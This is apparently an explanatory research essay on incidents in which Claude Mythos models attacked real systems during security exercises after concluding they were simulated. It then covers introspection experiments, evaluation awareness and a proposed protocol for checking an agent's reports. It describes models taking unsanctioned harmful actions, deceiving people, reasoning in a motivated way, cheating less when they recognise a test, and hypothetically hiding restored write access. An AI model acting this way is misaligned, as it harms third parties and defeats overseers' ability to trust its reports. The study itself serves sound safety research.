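Anthropic first explained the incidents on 30 July as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings.) The models had been told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they met were simulated. Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped when it recognised a real target, and cautiously took this as consistent with more advanced models responding better.

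Critics objected that a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it believes. They suspected the models of adopting whichever belief let them finish the task while appearing to behave well, and thought Mythos 5's argument from the date was too weak to be an honest inference. They also said the three models couldn't be ranked because each was in a different exercise, and proposed replaying the same transcripts with other models, inserting contrary beliefs and reading the activations. A more lenient reading was that Mythos 5 was confused and would have stopped if it had understood where it was.

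By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as poor containment. It left open how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. On 9 September, after the experiments were done, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now judged that the models had been biased towards continuing when they interpreted what they saw, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

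The experiments support the September account better than either simple confusion or deliberate deceit. Confusion doesn't explain why Mythos 5's doubts faded as evidence accumulated, or why it kept acting the same way even when evidence changed what it said. Deceit would require the model to have known the host was real, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The one-line statement that the host was real also stopped the original plan, which would be odd if the model had already been certain of it.

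Pressure to finish the task seems to be part of the cause, since a model that can stop has less reason to look for an interpretation that lets it continue. In another replay, Anthropic gave the internal model a command for ending the exercise without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When the replay began after the model's target had shut down, the model used the command every time within four turns. When it began where the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model used the command within ten turns 40% of the time.

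Training may have taught the models to assume they were in a simulation. Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. The agent itself faces the problem of rare mismatches here, since always assuming a simulation would make it highly accurate but cause it to miss every real system. Attacking a real system does far more harm than holding back in a simulation, so even a small chance that a target is real should count against attacking it.

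The false statement in the prompt clearly contributed. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the network, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

The behaviour doesn't seem to require a false statement about internet access, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions across all the models it tested, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,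 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the test was fictional.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Language models graded most of the answers and reasoning, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. There is less reason to trust the comparison between the 79% and the 1%, because one figure comes from answers to a question and the other from a grader's classification of free text.

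METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It appears to have published no findings on them by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, is separate from that investigation and relies only on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has released only the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders cannot examine the others.

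### Whether newer models notice more

Anthropic replayed the incidents with other models, as critics had suggested. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. From the point where the internal model had begun to attack its neighbours, Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% of replays and Opus 5 in almost none. When asked whether the systems were real, Mythos 5.1 said yes in about 65% of replies for the first transcript and 79% for the second. Mythos 5 said yes in at most about 22% for either. The newer models were reading another model's reasoning, which they may find easier to doubt than their own.

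Anthropic also built new exercises on a simulated internet that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three did so only when they concluded in their reasoning that some or all of the situation was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often.

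In these exercises, though, the conclusion was correct. A model that recognizes a simulation less often when it is in one is making more mistakes, even if they are safe ones. It may have become better at telling real systems from simulated ones, or it may only have moved its threshold and now treat more environments of both kinds as real. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model in both kinds of environment and reporting how often it judges each to be real. The two sets of results come from different situations and questions, so they can't be combined into a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

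Moving the threshold would still prevent harm, and training can apparently move it. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it in a wider range of environments that teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding a model only for accepting that it can't complete a blocked task. In simulated tests, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the partly trained version that both started from.

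A model can also behave better in a simulated test because it recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a model's internal sense of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

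## How an agent's report about its own world model can be checked

Suppose an agent reports that /workspace is read-only. Whether the report is true, whether it reflects what the model represents internally, and whether it governs what the agent does next are separate questions, and their answers can differ. An agent that guesses can be right without any evidence. An agent that has registered the failed write may still report success because its training rewarded confident endings. An agent can also describe the problem correctly and keep trying to write to the folder.

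Anyone can check whether the report is true by looking at the folder's permissions, and the agent's later commands show whether it acted accordingly. An agent's actions don't always match what it says. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Claude Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the UK AISI exercise in which the model had attacked real people. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

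Checking whether a report reflects the model's internal state is much harder. Someone who can inspect the folder may not need to know this, but it matters when nobody can easily check the world, for example when an agent reports that a customer has probably moved house. A report that depends on the right internal state is more likely to stay accurate in untested situations than one that depends on a cue found only in the test. Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, try to distinguish these two kinds of report.

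### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot learn from its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts. In one example, the model had to give the second letter of the country it would add to the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", so the right reply was "o" if it would have added Togo. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained another model to predict the first model's responses, using the same number and mix of examples.

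Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions. GPT-4o is a stronger model overall than Llama 3.1 70B, but it predicted Llama's behaviour 17 percentage points less accurately than Llama did. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour. The models failed when the prediction required reasoning about a long output such as a story, and their skill at predicting their own behaviour did not carry over to related tasks.

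An agent that can predict its own behavior could say in advance whether it would check a folder's permissions before writing to it. That would help people find untested assumptions, but it would not show that the agent notices when one fails. For example, an agent that assumes /workspace is writable can correctly predict that it will try to save its file there, even if the folder is read-only. Self-prediction also failed on long outputs, and a terminal run is a long output.

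Other tests found no sign that models have privileged access to their own states, meaning access that an observer of their inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar failure with judgements of grammar and calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

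*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment that comes closer to the case of a wrong world model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models a claim that contradicted their training, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model represented the belief from training and the contradicting claim, and sorted each strength into one of three classes. The model then had to predict the class from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the belief from training and 54% about the contradicting claim, compared with 33% for random guessing.

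Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained a simple classifier on only the initial numerical representations of the two names, here "Paris" and "Rome". It scored 49% and 57%. The model may therefore have been responding to something like how common the names are, rather than to its beliefs. An agent asked how firmly it believes that /workspace is writable could likewise base its answer on the folder's name.

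### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the internal state that the model had to report. He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" a certain word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector v for the concept. He then added a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer while the model answered another question:

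h′ = h + αv

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how the detection works in smaller models. The table shows results from the best layer for the first three models and from one chosen setting for Gemma.

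| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. When Qwen was wrong, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly found that detecting an injection and naming it depended on largely different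 parts of the network.

These models give false reports more readily than the zeros in the last column suggest. The zeros come from trials without an injection, and an injection can push a model towards saying yes to other questions too. At a setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its detection rate at that setting, so the push towards saying yes doesn't account for all of the detections.

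In small models, a general bias towards "yes" caused by the injection may account for all apparent detections of injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected thoughts into models and asked them unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the models towards "yes" as much on these questions as on the one about injected thoughts, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) explains apparent detections in the same way. But Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

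Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raised a different objection: a model could pass Lindsey's test by reporting anything unusual, because only the trials with an injection were unusual. They added trials in which nobody changed the activations but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They still could not reliably tell the two cases apart when "manipulation of the text" was offered as an answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel conclude that passing the original test is insufficient evidence that models can introspect, but they do not conclude that models cannot.

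### What injections have in common with a locked folder

Success at detecting injections shows that a report can depend on an internal state, which earlier experiments had not established. It doesn't show that a model would notice a failed assumption, because an injection disturbs the network without leaving a trace in the text, while a locked folder affects the model only through text.

For an agent in a terminal, a general sense that something is unusual could be useful whatever its source. But if detection works without access to content, an agent may be right that something is wrong and invent the cause. For example, it could correctly report a problem with its write but wrongly blame a full disk. The terminal experiments showed a similar gap between recognising a change and diagnosing it. This is a reason to score whether an agent notices a problem separately from how it explains it.

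An agent's denial that anything is wrong is also weak evidence. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in trials without one. Later layers suppressed this preference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found components in Gemma that produce "no" unless earlier components turn them down. An agent that reports nothing wrong may therefore still contain evidence of a problem, which a probe might detect.

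Lindsey set four conditions for calling a report introspective. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The dependence must be internal, so the model can't infer the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just put the state into words. His experiments do not establish the last condition directly.

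Most useful reports about a folder would not meet the condition that the dependence be internal. If an agent writes "permission denied, so I can't use this folder" in its chain of thought and later reports the problem, it may have just read its own note. The report is still true and helpful, but someone who has read the transcript would learn nothing new from it.

Later designs make reports easier to verify. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks the model where in the text an injection occurred, so experimenters can score the answer without interpreting free text. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share an internal computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares reports under a real intervention with reports under a sham intervention and under a random disturbance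 of matched impact. It also compares them with the guesses of an observer who sees only the text. The random disturbance fully matched the real intervention's impact in only one of the paper's models.

### A test protocol for the read-only folder

Experimenters could test an agent's reports by combining these controls with planted changes. They would make two copies of each task, identical except that /workspace is read-only in one. Some of the unchanged copies should contain a harmless oddity, such as an unfamiliar folder name or an unrelated warning. These oddities serve the same purpose as the prompts about an obsession, because an agent that reacts to anything unusual will raise false alarms on them.

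The experimenters would record whatever the agent says unprompted during the run. At fixed points, they would also copy the run and ask the copy which folders it can write to, so that the original continues without seeing the question. A program can compare the answer with the real permissions. Calling /workspace writable in a changed run is a miss, and calling it unwritable in an unchanged run is a false alarm. Anyone grading the unprompted remarks should not know whether they come from a changed or an unchanged run.

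One of the questions should come before the agent has seen any evidence about the permissions. At that point, each answer should be equally common in both versions. If the frequencies differ, the set-up is revealing the change in a way the experimenters did not intend.

The next step is to edit the evidence and see whether the report follows. The experimenters cut a changed run just after the failed write, alter one thing and ask again. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

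| Transcript before the question | Reports /workspace as unwritable |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error message | 80% |
| Error replaced by the normal output of a write | 5% |
| Error kept, an unrelated line altered | 79% |
| Error kept, the agent's own remark about it removed | 45% |

The first two rows would show that the report depends on the evidence, and the third would show that editing alone doesn't change the report. The last row would show that many of the reports depended on the agent's earlier words as well as on the error. The test should also include the reverse edit, inserting an error message into an unchanged run.

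A report that follows the evidence may still have no effect on the agent's actions, as happened when Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript. The experimenters should therefore record whether the agent stops relying on the folder. Suppose it reports the problem in 200 of 250 changed runs, and changes its plan in 150 of those 200 (75%) and in 20 of the other 50 (40%). The agent would then be more likely to change its plan when it reports the problem, but it could do either without the other. To test whether the report itself affects the agent's actions, the experimenters could replay runs with the report inserted into the agent's reasoning or removed from it.

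### A second reader of the same transcript

To test for privileged access, the experimenters would give another model the same transcript, including the chain of thought, and ask it the same question about the folder:

advantage = accuracy of the agent's report − accuracy of the other model's answer

We can learn little from the comparison if the other model is much weaker, because the agent would seem to have privileged access when it was only better at reading terminal output. The experimenters should also train the other model on examples of the agent's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did.

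For a question about the folder, the advantage will probably be close to zero, since whatever the agent has learned about the folder during the task is in its context. That would mean an outside monitor could do the same job, not that the report is defective. The choice between them would then depend on cost and on which is harder to mislead.

The agent is more likely to have an advantage on questions about itself. The experimenters could ask how likely the agent is to save its file in /workspace, then replay the run from that point 50 times and count how often it does. If the agent predicts its own choices better than the other model can, it has some access to the expectation behind its plan. This test extends Binder and colleagues' design from single answers to an agent's decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it works over long runs.

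With access to the weights, the experimenters could test more directly whether the report depends on an internal representation. They would train a probe to read from the activations whether the agent expects a folder to be writable. Then, in an unchanged run, they would shift the activations in the probe's "unwritable" direction. As a control, they would apply a random shift that affects the model's output by a similar amount. A shift can also make a model say "read-only" without changing what it expects, so the experimenters should ask a question whose answer doesn't contain those words, such as the number of a folder in a list.

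### How many runs the test needs

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 unchanged runs and no false alarm, the false-alarm rate f is at most 1.0%. Some of the injection experiments had fewer trials, so the same formula gives them looser limits. Lindsey's 100 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and the 30 with Qwen are compatible with a rate of almost 10%. A single false alarm in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 470 runs in total with no second false alarm.

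For a detection rate p measured over n changed runs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

If an agent detects the change in 80% of 250 changed runs, the margin of error is 5.0 points, so the true rate is probably between 75% and 85%. Halving the margin would take about 1,000 runs. A test with 300 unchanged and 250 changed runs is practical for short terminal tasks. But if only one folder in 100 were locked, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that more than half of all alarms were false.

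Both formulas assume independent runs. Ten attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so they carry less information than ten attempts at different tasks. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.3, 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent runs. The limit on the false-alarm rate rises to roughly 3.6%, and the margin on the detection rate grows to 9.5 points. Many tasks with one or two attempts each are therefore better than a few tasks with many attempts.

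Comparing the agent with another model takes fewer runs than estimating each one separately, because both judge the same transcripts. If they disagree on 10% of 250 runs, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so an advantage of 5 points would just be detectable but one of 2 points would not. All of these figures would apply only to locked folders, so a claim about failed assumptions in general would need tests with many kinds of change.

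### Questions that create the doubt they measure

An agent that had noticed nothing may start to doubt its folder when someone asks whether anything has changed. The wording of the question can also affect how often an agent reports a problem when there is none. When Lindsey's prompt explained the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 never reported an injected concept in trials without one. When he instead asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of its 50 answers in the trials with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

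Explaining the experiment worked better here than asking an open question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise found more false alarms and fewer detections when the prompt gave no explanation. It also found no false alarms when a prompt understated how common injections were and told the model to be conservative. Naming the possible problem in the prompt can therefore make reports more accurate, but that accuracy applies to agents that have been warned.

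If a question merely encourages doubt, the unchanged runs will reveal this, because false alarms will rise along with detections. Those runs don't show whether the agent would have raised the problem unprompted, which a user would ordinarily need it to do. Experimenters should therefore report two detection rates, one for problems the agent volunteers and one for problems it reports when asked. Asking which folders the agent can write to is more neutral than asking whether /workspace is locked, because it doesn't indicate which folder, if any, has a problem.

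### Training that teaches the wording of doubt

Developers can train an agent to express doubt more often, or to give better-calibrated confidence, without making it better at noticing problems. Training can also change how often a model reports what it detects. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma before any chat training claimed that a concept had been injected into its activations in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been. After chat training, it made no false claims and reported 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, it reported 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. This suggests that most of the unreported injections were missed because the model had learned to avoid claiming inner states, not because it couldn't detect them.

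Training can lower an agent's detection rate by discouraging it from reporting a mismatch, or raise the rate by teaching it a stock phrase. To tell whether detection has really improved, experimenters should test the agent on kinds of changes that were left out of training. For example, they could train it only on locked folders, then test it with a renamed command or a missing table. They should also ask for answers in a form that training did not cover, such as a list of usable folders. If the agent has learned only a phrase, its reports will no longer match the evidence in these tests.

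### Agents that suspect a test

A planted change can make an agent suspect a test. The agent may then search for a trap and find the locked folder sooner than it would in ordinary work, or it may decide that the lock is part of the exercise and not worth mentioning. If the agent is equally suspicious with and without the change, any extra false alarms will appear in the unchanged runs. But those runs can't be used to correct for suspicion that the change itself causes, or to determine how the agent would behave in real use.

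Recent models consider that they might be in a test in nearly every alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show that the model can recognise tests, since it might consider the same thing during ordinary work. It also doesn't show that the thought changed what the model did. cheema similarly criticises Anthropic's own figures, which connect the model's sense of being tested to specific choices but give little indication of the effect's size or direction.

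OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, which is close to the case of the locked folder (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially. Naming a false objective worsened them.

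An agent's behavior may therefore depend on what it thinks a test is for. It may report the locked folder and leave it alone if it thinks the test measures respect for restrictions, but it may restore write access without reporting it if it thinks the test measures persistence.

A newer model did respond to a one-line notice. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, so this result doesn't clearly contradict OpenAI's. The experiment was also quick and used a single environment.

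The folder test could include the same comparison. The experimenters could run some pairs with no notice, some with a notice that this is a test, and some with a true or false statement of the test's purpose. If detection and false-alarm rates stay the same across these conditions, suspicion probably matters little. If detection is much higher when the agent knows the purpose, the rate without a notice is the better guide to ordinary use, though it may still be too high if the agent has guessed the purpose.

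More realistic tests would also help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work inside an AI company, and four models could not reliably tell the runs from real use. None was newer than a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and more recent models may be harder to convince. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using records of ordinary work in which a folder was locked by accident, and matching them with runs of similar tasks in which it was not. They would lose control over what changed and when, but the agent would have no planted change to recognise.
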